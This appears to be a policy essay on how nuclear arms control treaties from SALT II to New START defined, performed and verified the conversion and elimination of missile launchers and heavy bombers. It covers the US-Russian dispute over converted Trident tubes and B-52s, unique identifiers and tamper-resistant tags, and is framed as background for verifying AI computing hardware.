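# How treaties verify that strategic launchers and bombers have been converted, and what carries over to AI computing hardware

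## Why treaties count launchers and bombers, and why conversion matters

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia (the Soviet Union until 1991) limit the long-range, or strategic, nuclear weapons that each country could use against the other's homeland, chiefly by limiting missile launchers and bombers. A country with more of these than a treaty allows can destroy the surplus or convert some of it. Conversion means altering a launcher or bomber so that it can no longer be used to deliver nuclear weapons, though it may still have a conventional role. Converted launchers and bombers no longer count toward the limit, so the other country has to decide whether to believe that the alteration did what the owner claims.

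### Launchers as a stand-in for warheads

A delivery system is the missile or aircraft that carries a nuclear weapon to its target. Strategic forces have three kinds. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based in underground silos or on large vehicles. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are kept in vertical tubes in a submarine's hull. The American SLBM is the Trident II, carried on Ohio-class submarines. Heavy bombers, such as the American B-52H and the Russian Tu-95MS, carry bombs and cruise missiles. The silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a ballistic missile is its launcher, and a treaty can count launchers separately from missiles. A submarine with 20 tubes has 20 launchers. A bomber has no separate launcher, so the aircraft itself is counted.

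These objects are hard to hide. A silo stays where its builders dug it, a missile submarine has to come into port, and a bomber needs a runway. Satellites can photograph all of them. The treaties' term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without setting foot in the other country, is national technical means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a background report for the US Congress, each party to the 1991 START treaty collected most of its information in this way. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced it, protected the method in law: Article X, in the text that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, bound each party not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to conceal things from them. (It made exceptions for weather shelters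 and for concealment practices at ICBM bases.)

The same text set when a newly built item began to count. A silo counted once workers had first installed and closed its door, a submarine's tubes once the submarine was launched, and a nuclear bomber once its airframe first left the assembly building. Each of these events happens outdoors or leaves something visible outdoors.

Warheads are hard to count because one fits in a truck and can sit in any guarded building. The negotiators of the 1991 treaty, START I, therefore chose not to count them directly. As the Congressional Research Service explains, each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads the treaty attributed to that type of missile. In most cases, this was the largest number the owner had ever tested on it. The numbers attributed to bombers did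 not reflect how many weapons they could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 or more weapons. An American bomber with such missiles counted as ten, though it could carry up to 20.

New START came closer to counting actual warheads. Each side declared how many warheads sat on each of its missiles, and up to ten times a year the other could pick one missile at a base and check the figure. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, since neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day. But the treaty did not track warheads once they came off their launchers, and most warheads were not on launchers. In March 2019 the treaty count stood at 1,365 American and 1,461 Russian warheads, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) put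 the two stockpiles at about 3,800 and 4,350. The uncounted warheads were in storage, outside any limit. The limited number of launchers and bombers that could carry them was a large part of what kept them from rapid use, so it matters a great deal whether a launcher removed from the count can still be used for nuclear weapons.

### From SALT II to New START

This line of treaties addressed conversion early, at first by banning it. Under SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, each side agreed to limit its launchers and not to convert launchers of shorter-range land-based missiles into ICBM launchers (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The worry was that a country might turn launchers that didn't count toward the limits into ones that should.

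START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, allowed each side 1,600 delivery systems and 6,000 attributed warheads. START II never entered into force. According to the text in Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, it would have required each side, by 1 January 2003, to eliminate its launchers for ICBMs with several warheads or convert them to launchers for single-warhead missiles. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not limit launchers. It also had no counting rules, so the United States counted bomber weapons stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons.

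New START restored the launcher limits. The US and Russian presidents signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, it entered into force on 5 February 2011, and each side had seven years to meet the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) reports that the parties extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, the only extension it allowed. It also reports that Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending implementation but would keep to the numerical limits, and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for one more year, but the United States did not respond. Nothing has replaced the treaty. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported in October 2026 that the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks, and that President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Vladimir Putin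 and Xi Jinping at a summit the following month.

Under every treaty that limits launchers, an item is accountable if it counts towards the limits. This legal status can differ from what the item actually carries. In the 2000s the United States refitted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. Because it left their missile compartments in place, START I still counted each boat as 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. The four boats therefore counted as 96 missiles and 768 warheads, none of which was on board. START I overcounted in this way, whereas Russia complains that New START let the United States leave out weapons that could still be there.

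### Three limits, and what "deployed" means

New START set three ceilings for each side:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads, counting those on deployed missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

The first and third limits overlap, but only the first is restricted to deployed systems. A silo with a Minuteman III missile inside it is a deployed launcher. If the crew removes the missile, the silo becomes non-deployed. The missile no longer counts toward the limit of 700, but the silo still counts toward the limit of 800. START I made no such distinction in practice. Under the text in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *START Treaty* (1994), a missile removed from a silo but kept at the same base still counted as if it were in the silo. New START treated a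 launcher as deployed only if it held a missile, as the State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains. Test launchers and training silos counted as non-deployed whatever they held. Bombers could also be non-deployed, for example while at a repair plant.

Treaties count empty launchers to prevent breakout, a rapid return to forces above the limits. The Arms Control Association describes New START's ceiling of 800 as a guard against this, since without it either side could keep a large reserve of empty silos, empty tubes and parked bombers and fill them in a crisis. The ceiling mattered more because the treaty did not limit spare missiles. In March 2019 the United States declared 239 Trident missiles that were not in launchers and 71 accountable tubes that stood empty. If the navy had filled every empty tube, it would have had 168 missiles left over. It needed some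 of these for test flights and maintenance, but the supply of launch tubes, rather than of missiles, limited how many it could deploy.

A converted launcher should not be counted if it can never fire a missile again. But if a shipyard could restore it in a few weeks, it differs little from the empty launchers that the 800 ceiling was meant to limit, even though it doesn't count toward that ceiling.

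### 800 or 901

The United States first came down to 800 launchers and bombers in the data published in October 2017. *New START Data* (2017), by Hans Kristensen, a nuclear analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the latest reductions to the removal of nuclear capability from bombers and a cut in the number of submarine launch tubes. Both were conversions. The air force modified 41 B-52Hs so that, according to the United States, they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. The navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in total.

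Russia objected almost as soon as the limits took effect in February 2018. In a statement TASS carried under the title *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, its foreign ministry said Russia could not confirm that these tubes and bombers were unfit for nuclear use. The ministry also objected that the United States had left four silos used for training out of the count. By October, it was saying that the American total was 101 above the limit (TASS, 2018).

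The table compares the two counts using the American declaration of 1 March 2019 (U.S. Department of State, 2019). The right-hand column is the declared figure plus the items that Russia would add.

| | United States' declaration | With the items Russia would add |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 454 | 458 |
| SLBM launchers | 280 | 336 |
| Heavy bombers | 66 | 107 |
| Total | 800 | 901 |

Of the disputed items, only the 41 bombers appear in the declaration, in a separate row for heavy bombers with non-nuclear armaments, outside the total. Two other entries are easy to mistake for disputed items because the numbers match. The 56 non-deployed ICBM launchers are Minuteman silos that were empty at the time and are included in the 800, not the 56 Trident tubes. The four test launchers are not the four training silos.

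The two governments agree on the arithmetic and on the number of tubes and aircraft, but they disagree over whether 97 conversions and four training silos should have left the count. The dispute affects only one of the three limits. The disputed tubes hold no missiles, so they would add nothing to the U.S. deployed total of 656. Counting all 41 bombers as deployed would raise that total to 697, still under the limit of 700, and would raise the warhead count from 1,365 to 1,406, well under the limit of 1,550. But restoring any of the disputed items would put the United States over the third limit, 800, because it was already at that number. Russia was at 760, which left it room for 40 more.

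The military importance of this is harder to judge. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) compared the uncounted American arms with the combined nuclear potential of Britain and France. The comparison is not absurd, since 56 refilled tubes would carry 448 warheads at eight per missile, the figure START I attributed to the Trident. But it describes what the United States could do after reversing every conversion and loading every tube, and in 2019 it had done neither. The political importance is clearer, because Moscow held that the matter had to be settled before any talks on extending the treaty, as *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Watch, March 20, 2019* (Reif and Taheran, 2019) recorded. The treaty was extended anyway. Three months later the Russian ministry was repeating the figure of 101, while Washington stood by its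 conversion procedures and said it was in full compliance (The New Daily, 2021).

The disagreement over the tubes and bombers runs together three questions that any claim of conversion raises, and which need different kinds of evidence.

The other side needs to know whether the owner actually carried out the conversion. The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt After Accusing U.S.* (2019) describes a December 2018 letter to members of Congress in which Russia acknowledged that its inspectors had seen the first modified B-52H. Russia doubted that anyone could verify the same work on the other 40.

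An inspector may confirm every cut cable and sealed hatch on the list and still think that the list is too short and that what remains is a nuclear bomber or a missile tube with a few parts missing. The dispute is then over whether the alterations remove the capability, which depends on engineering and on what the treaty meant by a launcher that can no longer launch.

The United States maintained that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and the Federation of American Scientists read the treaty the same way. That reading may well be legally correct, but it leaves the other side to worry that a conversion could later be reversed. In February 2026, within weeks of the treaty's expiry, the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was ready to restore the nuclear capability of its converted B-52s if ordered, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*.

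## Elimination and conversion: the two ways out of the count

New START gave each side two ways to take a surplus launcher or bomber out of the count. The owner could eliminate it, which in practice meant wrecking it, or convert it and keep it for other work. Part Three of the Protocol, the technical document attached to the treaty, set the rules for both. START I's protocol on the same subject gave the owner much less choice, and the choices New START added contributed a good deal to the later dispute over American launch tubes and bombers.

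### What the two words meant

The general provisions at the start of Part Three defined elimination and conversion by their results. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary the US government wrote for the Senate, an eliminated item was inoperable, so that it "can no longer be used as a strategic offensive arm". (The treaty called the missiles, launchers and bombers it limited "strategic offensive arms".) The treaty no longer applied to such an item. A converted launcher or bomber had been made "incapable of employing ICBMs, SLBMs, or nuclear armaments for heavy bombers", and its owner could then use it for any purpose not inconsistent with the treaty.

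Elimination therefore ended an item's treaty status, while conversion only took it out of the totals. The United States still had to declare its converted bombers and the bases where it kept them. The owner also had to carry out conversions using procedures whose results the other party could confirm. The definition of elimination had no such clause, presumably because a bomber in two pieces is visibly unusable. A converted bomber can still fly, and a submarine with converted tubes can still go to sea, so the other party has to confirm that an intact machine has lost a particular capability. The conversion clause left open what would happen if the other party inspected a converted item and was not satisfied.

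The treaty also used "conversion" for refitting a launcher to fire a different type of missile, but a silo refitted this way stayed in the count. Each party could choose which missiles to put in its launchers, and only had to notify the other and show it the first refitted launcher of each type. A silo emptied for maintenance still counted as a non-deployed launcher, and its owner only had to report the change within five days.

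An accident could remove an item from the count without any elimination procedure. Under START I, the owner's judgment that an accident had destroyed the item was enough. The owner notified the other side, and the item stopped counting from the date of the loss. If the item was damaged beyond repair but still existed, START I required the owner to eliminate it by the ordinary procedure. New START accepted such damage as elimination. According to the American commentary on the treaty, an item is beyond repair if recovering or repairing it would cost too much to be practical.

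An owner could also make a missile or bomber inoperable and put it in a museum, which the treaties called static display. Under START I, the other side could inspect the exhibit before it went on show, and an owner that later took it off display had to destroy it in full. START I never specified how to make an exhibit inoperable, but it required owners to remove at least a third of each wing or the whole vertical tail fin from bombers that became ground trainers.

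### Destroying missiles and silos

A solid-fuel missile is a stack of rocket motors, or stages, each of them a case packed with propellant. New START required the owner to destroy only the bottom one. This fitted its counting rules, which treated the first stage as the missile whenever a country stored its missiles in sections, as the United States does. The owner could choose among these methods:

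- explode the first-stage motor, after which it had to do nothing more;
- burn out the propellant, and then either make a hole at least one metre across in the empty case or cut the case into two roughly equal pieces;
- wash out the propellant, and then crush the case, flatten it or cut it into two roughly equal pieces.

Burning and washing both leave a whole case that a factory might refill, so the treaty also required the owner to ruin the case. The owner then notified the other party that the work was complete and had to leave the remains in the open for 60 days, where satellites could photograph them. During the first 30 of those days, the other party could also send inspectors. If the owner had saved up a batch of cases, it had to display them for only 30 days. Some missiles are kept until firing in a sealed tube called a launch canister. The owner cut the canister in two, displayed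 the halves for 60 days, and could then reuse the pieces but not export them.

START I had required much more for missiles for mobile launchers. Under the U.S. State Department's text of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996), inspectors confirmed the type and number of the missiles before the work began, then watched it. The owner had to destroy the motor cases and nozzles of every stage, the skirts that joined the stages, and the front section that had carried the warheads. It could keep the warheads, which it had already removed. START I set no procedure for missiles for silos or submarines. The owner only had to make those inoperable and report that it had done so.

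New START listed two methods for eliminating silos and let the owner devise another. START I's single method shows how much work elimination took. Crews moved missiles and support equipment at least 1,000 metres away, because equipment left near the hole would have made satellite pictures harder to read. They removed or destroyed the silo door, then destroyed the upper part of the silo by either digging it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blasting it to at least six. They had 180 days to finish, and the hole then had to stay open for another 90.

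New START shortened this display to 60 days, but it also gave the other side the right to inspect the destroyed silo during the first 30 days. START I had not granted that right. Its negotiators relied on satellites alone to verify silo eliminations because they reasoned that satellites could show everything that mattered.

### Destroying mobile launchers, bombers and submarine tubes

A road-mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle with a mechanism that raises the missile upright before firing. START I required the owner to remove this mechanism and cut its frame in two, away from the factory-made joints, where mechanics could most easily put it back together. The owner also had to cut off the mountings, remove the launch equipment and saw at least 0.78 metres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The owner could then use the vehicle for other purposes, as the Soviet Union had wanted.

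The same rules banned attaching anything to the shortened chassis that would make it longer again. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, the American commentary on START I's rules, gives the reason for this ban. After eliminating its SS-23 launchers under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union had welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. The 1987 treaty's rules required the chassis to be cut but did not forbid lengthening it afterwards.

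New START kept fixed rules for eliminating mobile launchers. The owner had to complete every step and could not substitute its own method. If the owner kept an eliminated launcher at a declared site, it had to paint the launcher so that it looked different from a working one in satellite images.

Under New START, the owner could eliminate a heavy bomber with one cut, by cutting off a wing, cutting off the tail or cutting the fuselage in two, so long as the cut was obviously not at an assembly joint. The pieces then lay in view of satellites for 60 days, and the treaty gave inspectors no part in confirming the result. START I had required the owner to sever the tail, take off both wings and cut the remaining fuselage in two. A bomber left the count as soon as the tail came off, but the owner had to make the other cuts within 60 days. According to the American commentary, the deadline was meant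 to prevent a build-up of bombers that no longer counted but were not fully destroyed.

START I also let inspectors check a bomber's type. The treaty counted bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying far more warheads than other bombers, so an owner could have gained by passing one off as another type. New START assigned the same number of warheads to each bomber it counted, so an owner had much less to gain from doing this.

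Submarine tubes were the most expensive items to remove from the count under START I. The owner had to take the entire missile section out of the boat or cut out all the tubes along with the surrounding hull, so a navy could not remove four tubes from the count and keep the other twenty. The boat had to stay visible to satellites for at least ten days after the owner reported the work complete, in case the owner had left the structural ribs in place or planned to start rebuilding the missile compartment once the satellites had passed. The boat could return to sea with a new section, but not with any vertical tube wide enough for that country's smallest submarine missile.

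### The owner's right to a new procedure

New START's general provisions let a party use a procedure it had developed itself to eliminate silos or to convert submarine tubes and bombers. This right did not extend to eliminating submarine tubes, solid-fuel missiles or mobile launchers, for which the party had to follow the treaty's listed procedures. The treaty listed no procedure for eliminating liquid-fuel missiles, so the owner chose one and named it in its notification.

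The owner had to describe a new procedure to the other party no later than five days after starting the work. The other party could then raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that discussed how the treaty was working, and ask for a demonstration. Drawings, diagrams and photographs could be enough for this, unless the two sides agreed to hold the demonstration on site. The commission recorded the procedure, and the owner could use it on other items of the same type. The owner also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type, whether the procedure was listed or new.

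None of this required the other party's consent. The American commentary for the Senate states that the owner "would not be obligated to delay the use of the new procedures" while the discussion went on. That commentary doesn't bind Russia, but the United States put this reading in writing when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty in 2010, years before anyone disputed a launch tube.

When the agreed procedures didn't cover an item, New START let the owner go ahead, whereas START I kept the item in the count until the two sides agreed on a method. The American B-2 bomber, for example, is a flying wing with no tail, so nobody could eliminate one by cutting off its tail section. The two sides also had no procedure for mobile missiles with a liquid-fuel stage. In both cases, START I required them to agree on one in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission before any elimination could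 begin. The commission could also change existing procedures, and it altered the rules for mobile missiles at least twice.

START I also relied on the word "incapable", but only for heavy bombers, the only items it allowed to leave the count through conversion. Its text on them was about as loose as New START's. The owner had to modify the weapons bays and external attachment points to make them incapable of carrying nuclear weapons, but the treaty gave no dimensions, named no parts to destroy and set no minimum time that undoing the work had to take. The converted bomber had to stay on the ground at a viewing site for up to 20 days so that inspectors could come, and its legal category changed only after they had inspected it or the period had ended. New START lengthened this period to 30 days. It also allowed conversion of submarine tubes, where START I had required major structural work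 on the hull.

### START II: concrete and a steel collar

Between these two treaties, negotiators specified a silo conversion down to the centimetre. The silos were for the SS-18, a very large Soviet missile with several warheads, which START II was meant to abolish. START I already required the destruction of 154 of the 308 SS-18 launchers. START II would have required Russia to destroy 64 of the rest and allowed it to convert up to 90 for a smaller missile with one warhead. According to the president's message in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), conversion was allowed because Russia was worried about the cost of moving to a force of single-warhead missiles, and reusing silos would save money.

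The crew would first open the silo door and remove the missile and its canister, then fill the bottom five metres of the silo with concrete. Near the top it would install a restrictive ring, a fixed collar that narrowed the opening to no more than 2.9 metres, less than the diameter of the SS-18. Russia could not place any missile canister wider than 2.5 metres in the converted silo, so the permitted missile would still have fit through the ring. The crew had to attach the ring so that nobody could remove it without destroying both the ring and its fastening.

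American inspectors could check all this with little more than a measuring device. Russia had to give 30 days' notice before pouring began. The inspectors could then either watch the whole pour with a clear view of the silo's base, or measure the silo's depth before and after. They could also measure the ring. Once converted silos were back in service, the inspectors would have had four extra inspections a year of the missiles in them, and could have looked for the ring again during those visits.

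To reverse a conversion, Russia would have had to break out five metres of concrete at the bottom of the shaft and cut away the ring, probably in view of satellites and with inspectors due to return. It would also have needed new missiles, because START II required it to destroy every SS-18 and every canister. Lawrence Eagleburger, the US secretary of state, told the president that the changes would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse", but did not claim that they would be permanent.

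The scheme was never tried, because START II never took effect. It also required less proof than New START's conversions did. A converted SS-18 silo would still have counted as a launcher with one warhead, so inspectors would have needed to show only that an SS-18 no longer fit, which they could do by measuring. It is harder to show that a submarine tube cannot launch any ballistic missile, or that a bomber cannot carry any nuclear weapon, because inspectors have to rule out every way of doing it.

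START II would have let each side move up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without altering their weapons equipment. If only some bombers of a type changed role, they would have had to look visibly different from those that stayed nuclear. The owner could have returned each bomber to nuclear duty once, after 90 days' notice. While in the conventional role, the bombers would not have counted toward START II's warhead limits, but they would still have counted toward START I's totals.

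### Why New START loosened the rules

Cost was one reason for New START's more flexible procedures. In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev told their negotiators to make verification simpler and less expensive than under START I, and New START's preamble repeated the aim. START I generally required bombers, submarines and mobile launchers to be destroyed at special facilities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* reported that by the mid-1990s the United States had moved all the bombers it planned to dismantle to a central site. New START let the owner do the work at any declared facility or wherever the item was located. The right to new procedures was also meant to allow for technology that did not exist in 2010.

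The other reason was political. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sides in 2010 were much less concerned with closing off possible ways to cheat than with maintaining cooperation and openness. Each also wanted to decide for itself what mix of missiles, submarines and bombers to keep. Detailed rules about where to cut had made sense when negotiators assumed the other side would look for a way round them, as the welded SS-23 vehicles suggested it might, but by 2010 the rules no longer seemed worth the expense.

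The gain was substantial, most clearly for submarines. Under START I's method, the United States would have had to remove whole missile sections to take its 56 tubes out of the count. That would have removed 48 tubes from two boats or 72 from three, and the navy would have lost those boats as missile submarines. New START let it keep all 14 submarines at sea with fewer missiles each, which suited a navy that wanted its missiles spread over as many hulls as possible. Russia got the lower number it had bargained for. Inspectors also gained, among other things, the right to visit destroyed silos.

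The parties gave up a physical standard that both had accepted in advance. An inspector at a START I silo could check whether the hole was eight metres deep. An inspector looking at a converted tube under New START had to judge whether the owner's chosen alterations made it incapable of launching a missile, and two competent engineers could disagree. The newer treaty provided for discussion and a demonstration in such cases, but set no depth, width or repair time that would settle the matter. In 2010 that probably seemed a reasonable concession. But the looser rules depended most on goodwill when the machine stayed intact, and little goodwill remained by the time the United States had finished its conversions.

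START I's rules would not have prevented every dispute. Its bomber standard was open to the same objection, and the SS-23 case shows that an owner can make every cut on a required list and still leave the other side uneasy. But its method for submarines would have prevented disputes over launch tubes, because removing the missile section removes the tubes. No treaty ranked its procedures by how hard they were to undo. The table ranks them by how much the owner would have to rebuild, with the hardest to undo first. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

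| Procedure | What the owner keeps | What reversal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's first stage exploded, or its empty case holed, cut or crushed (New START) | Upper stages and warheads | A new first-stage motor |
| Submarine's missile section removed (START I) | The rest of the boat | A new missile section, with tubes and hull |
| Bomber cut through its main structure (three places under START I, one under New START) | Engines, equipment and pieces of airframe | Rebuilding the severed structure |
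| Silo dug out to eight metres or blasted to six (START I) | The lower part of the shaft | A new upper shaft and door |
| SS-18 silo fitted with concrete and a ring (START II, never in force) | A working silo for a smaller missile | Removing the concrete and ring, and building new SS-18s |
| Mobile launcher stripped and shortened (START I) | A usable vehicle | A new raising mechanism and mountings, and a longer chassis |
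| Submarine tube or bomber converted by the owner's own procedure (New START) | Nearly the whole submarine or aircraft | Whatever the chosen procedure makes necessary; the treaty set no minimum |
| Bomber moved to a conventional role (START II, never in force) | The whole aircraft | 90 days' notice and no work on its weapons equipment |

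## What declarations, unique identifiers and visible differences each prove

When the United States converted a bomber under New START, it told Russia in a formal message. The aircraft carried a number, so Russian inspectors could match it to the message, and it had to differ visibly from bombers of the same type that kept their nuclear role. The number helps to establish identity, meaning that this is the same aircraft the United States listed as a nuclear bomber a year earlier. The visible difference shows category, the legal class in which the owner has declared the aircraft. An inspector can be certain of both without knowing the aircraft's capability, which is whether it could still deliver a nuclear weapon.

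### The shared database

Article VII of New START set up a common database of both sides' missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, each side had 45 days from signature to provide diagrams of its bases. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and each side then had 45 days, until 22 March, to supply its first full set of data, correct as of 5 February. By the same deadline, it also had to supply photographs of any type it had not already photographed for START I.

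Updates followed every six months. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 quotes the rule that each update was due within 30 days of the end of the six-month period, with the first period starting on the first day of the month after the treaty took effect. New START figures are therefore usually dated 1 March or 1 September.

An owner can move or alter many weapons in six months, so the treaty also required notifications, formal messages in which one party told the other of a change in a treaty-limited item. The five-day report on an emptied silo was one example. Most notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each country, which exist to exchange them. Some had to arrive before the event. For example, the owner had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, which gave the other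 side time to follow the movement by satellite.

A declaration proves nothing on its own, because the owner writes it, but it gives the other side something definite to check. If the owner has declared 20 nuclear bombers at an air base and inspectors find 21, they have found a violation, even if they know nothing about the rest of the fleet. Without the declaration, they would have learned only that the base has 21 bombers. This works best when the declaration is detailed, because a single visit can refute a figure for one base but could hardly ever refute a national total of 800.

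When a country declares that it has converted a bomber, the other side can check whether that bomber is at the stated base and belongs in the non-nuclear row of the database. But it can't check from a distance whether workers have removed the bomber's ability to carry nuclear weapons.

The treaty's last years give some idea of how useful the messages were. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023, when it formally told the United States that it was suspending the treaty. The United States withheld its own six-monthly data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June. In its report on 2024, the State Department told Congress that it had lost "a principal means of obtaining information" on Russian eliminations and conversions. It still judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits that year. It could not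 rule out a small excess of deployed warheads for part of the year, and it conceded that restoring data and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about how many were deployed.

Much the same is probably true of conversions, although warheads are harder to see than bombers and the department had a reason to stress the loss, because it was making a legal case against Russia. Satellite images might show a whole bomber fleet passing through a repair plant to regain its nuclear role, but a single aircraft would look as if it were there for routine maintenance.

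New START also had a more general provision for doubtful cases. A party that thought its own actions might look ambiguous had to take steps to reassure the other, for instance by explaining in advance why it was raising the readiness of some of its forces. Because this duty depended on the party's own judgment, a party that was sure of its conversions owed no extra explanation under this article, even if the other side had doubts. The other side could take those doubts to the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

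Outsiders could check very little of this. Neither side could publish identifiers, base diagrams or geographic coordinates unless both agreed in the commission. Both could publish the totals for the three limits, and each could release other data about its own forces. The public argument over whether the United States had 800 launchers and bombers or 901 therefore relied on totals, since only the two governments had the records of individual aircraft.

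### Numbers that follow one object

If a satellite photographs 20 bombers at one base on Monday and 20 at another on Thursday, the owner may have 40 bombers, or it may have flown the same 20 across the country. A unique identifier, a non-repeating alphanumeric number applied to a single item, lets inspectors tell which. If they read the numbers at both bases and find the same 20, the photographs show 20 bombers, not 40.

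START I used identifiers only on ICBMs for mobile launchers. The US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* shows that inspectors could read the identifiers, with some exceptions, on both deployed and non-deployed missiles, and that for some missiles they read the number from the launch canister. The owner also had to give the number whenever it reported a change involving one of these missiles. The treaty presumably singled out mobile missiles because they were the hardest to track, since they could be driven from place to place and so, unlike silos, couldn't be identified by their location.

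New START required an identifier on every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. Citing a State Department fact sheet, Liang (2011) reported in *START Compliance* that the two sides would include each bomber's identifier in the data they exchanged, and that inspectors could confirm it.

The treaty did not require identifiers on launchers. Each Trident missile had one, but submarine tubes did not, whether they were empty for maintenance or permanently converted. In March 2019 the United States had 71 empty tubes that counted toward the limit and 56 converted tubes that did not. Russia could have read the identifier on every Trident missile in the American stockpile without learning which of those 127 tubes could accept a missile.

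This apparent loophole probably made little practical difference. A tube is built into the hull, so nobody can move it to another boat, and its position identifies it well enough once an inspector knows which submarine it is on. If the navy had secretly restored one converted tube and disabled another on the same boat, the number of working tubes, which the treaty limited, would have stayed the same. Numbering each tube would not have answered Russia's complaint that the converted tubes might still be able to launch missiles.

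Identifiers matter more for bombers because aircraft of the same type look alike and move between bases, so inspectors can't tell them apart by location.

### Tags that resist copying

The owner makes and applies a plain number, so the owner can put the same number on two objects or move it from one to another. While START I was under negotiation, the United States tried to develop tags that would prevent this. Fuller (2006), who managed the last years of this work for the US Department of Energy, describes it in *US START TID Development Program*.

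Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began developing a tag for the first stages of ballistic missiles in the mid-1980s. In about 1988 another weapons laboratory, Livermore, defeated the tag in a covert test for the US military's Joint Staff. Partly out of embarrassment, the government then paid for a much larger programme in which one laboratory developed a tag and another tried to defeat it. The designers assumed a cheat with an unlimited budget, sophisticated methods and unsupervised access to the tag between inspections. They also assumed the cheat would know exactly how the tag worked, so they used no hidden features. A tag passed only if nobody could counterfeit it or remove it without damaging the missile.

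The designs mostly relied on randomness. To make a reflective particle tag, an inspector applies a clear adhesive full of small flakes of hematite, a shiny iron mineral, which set at random angles. A reader clamps onto the tag and photographs it under light from four directions, each of which lights up a different pattern of flakes. On a later visit, the inspector takes the same pictures again and compares the two sets. A forger would have to reproduce the angle of every flake, which even the tag's maker can't do. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, wrote that the designers meant the tags to withstand copying and transfer after years in the hands of "a very determined adversary". Tolk worked at Sandia, which had developed the tag, but Livermore had tested both the first version and the improved one.

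Another design used ultrasound to record features of the missile's own casing, so there was no label to peel off. A tag based on the electrical behaviour of tangled metal, such as steel wool, did worse because its readings were hard to reproduce. Several methods that recorded fine surface detail also did worse because they didn't work well in the conditions a missile would meet in service.

A Pentagon-led working group accepted the reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic method in 1991 and 1992, after the government had spent $30 million over six years. The Defense Department made multiple copies and began to train inspectors. But START I, signed in July 1991, did not use them. Its identifiers were, in Fuller's words, "host supplied, host applied", meaning that the inspected country made and attached them and the inspectors could only read them. New START also used plain numbers. Fuller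 does not know why the treaties left the tags out, but suggests that one or both governments found them too complicated or too intrusive, or that the reason was American political expediency.

A tag that nobody can copy would prevent a country from showing the same converted bomber several times under different numbers. It would not show that the conversion worked, because a tag on the fuselage gives the same reading whether or not the bomber can release a nuclear weapon.

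Inspectors can also use a tag as a seal by gluing it across a joint, so that anyone who opens the joint breaks the tag. They could seal a plate over the place where removed equipment would have to go back, and an intact tag on their next visit would be good evidence that nobody had put it back that way. This would address reconversion, which a plain number cannot do. It would also require one country's inspectors to glue tags to the other's working bombers, which military owners have tended to dislike.

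Sandia's "Buddy Tag", an idea from the early 1990s, is meant to avoid that objection by keeping the tag separate from the weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues revived it in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* for future limits on individual warheads, where a country might refuse to have anything attached to a warhead for safety or secrecy reasons. The owner has one tag for each warhead it may keep, and must be able to produce a tag for each one that inspectors find. This can show that the owner has no more warheads than tags, but not that a particular warhead is the one inspectors saw last year, which they would need to know to follow a converted item over time.

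### Visible differences, from SALT II onward

A bomber's category depends on treaty definitions as well as its hardware. START I sorted heavy bombers by armament or purpose, and the US State Department's *Definitions Annex* lists five categories: those equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, those equipped for other nuclear weapons, those equipped for non-nuclear weapons, test bombers and training bombers. The category could affect what the other side was allowed to inspect. Under New START, for example, inspectors had no right to inspect test bombers, so the treaty limited each side to ten of them.

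SALT II had already required the parties to tell such aircraft apart without inspectors. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) presumed that every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted. An owner could exclude one only if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The difference had to be visible to satellites or other national technical means and relate to what the aircraft could do, so the lack of a bomb bay would presumably have qualified but a new coat of paint would not.

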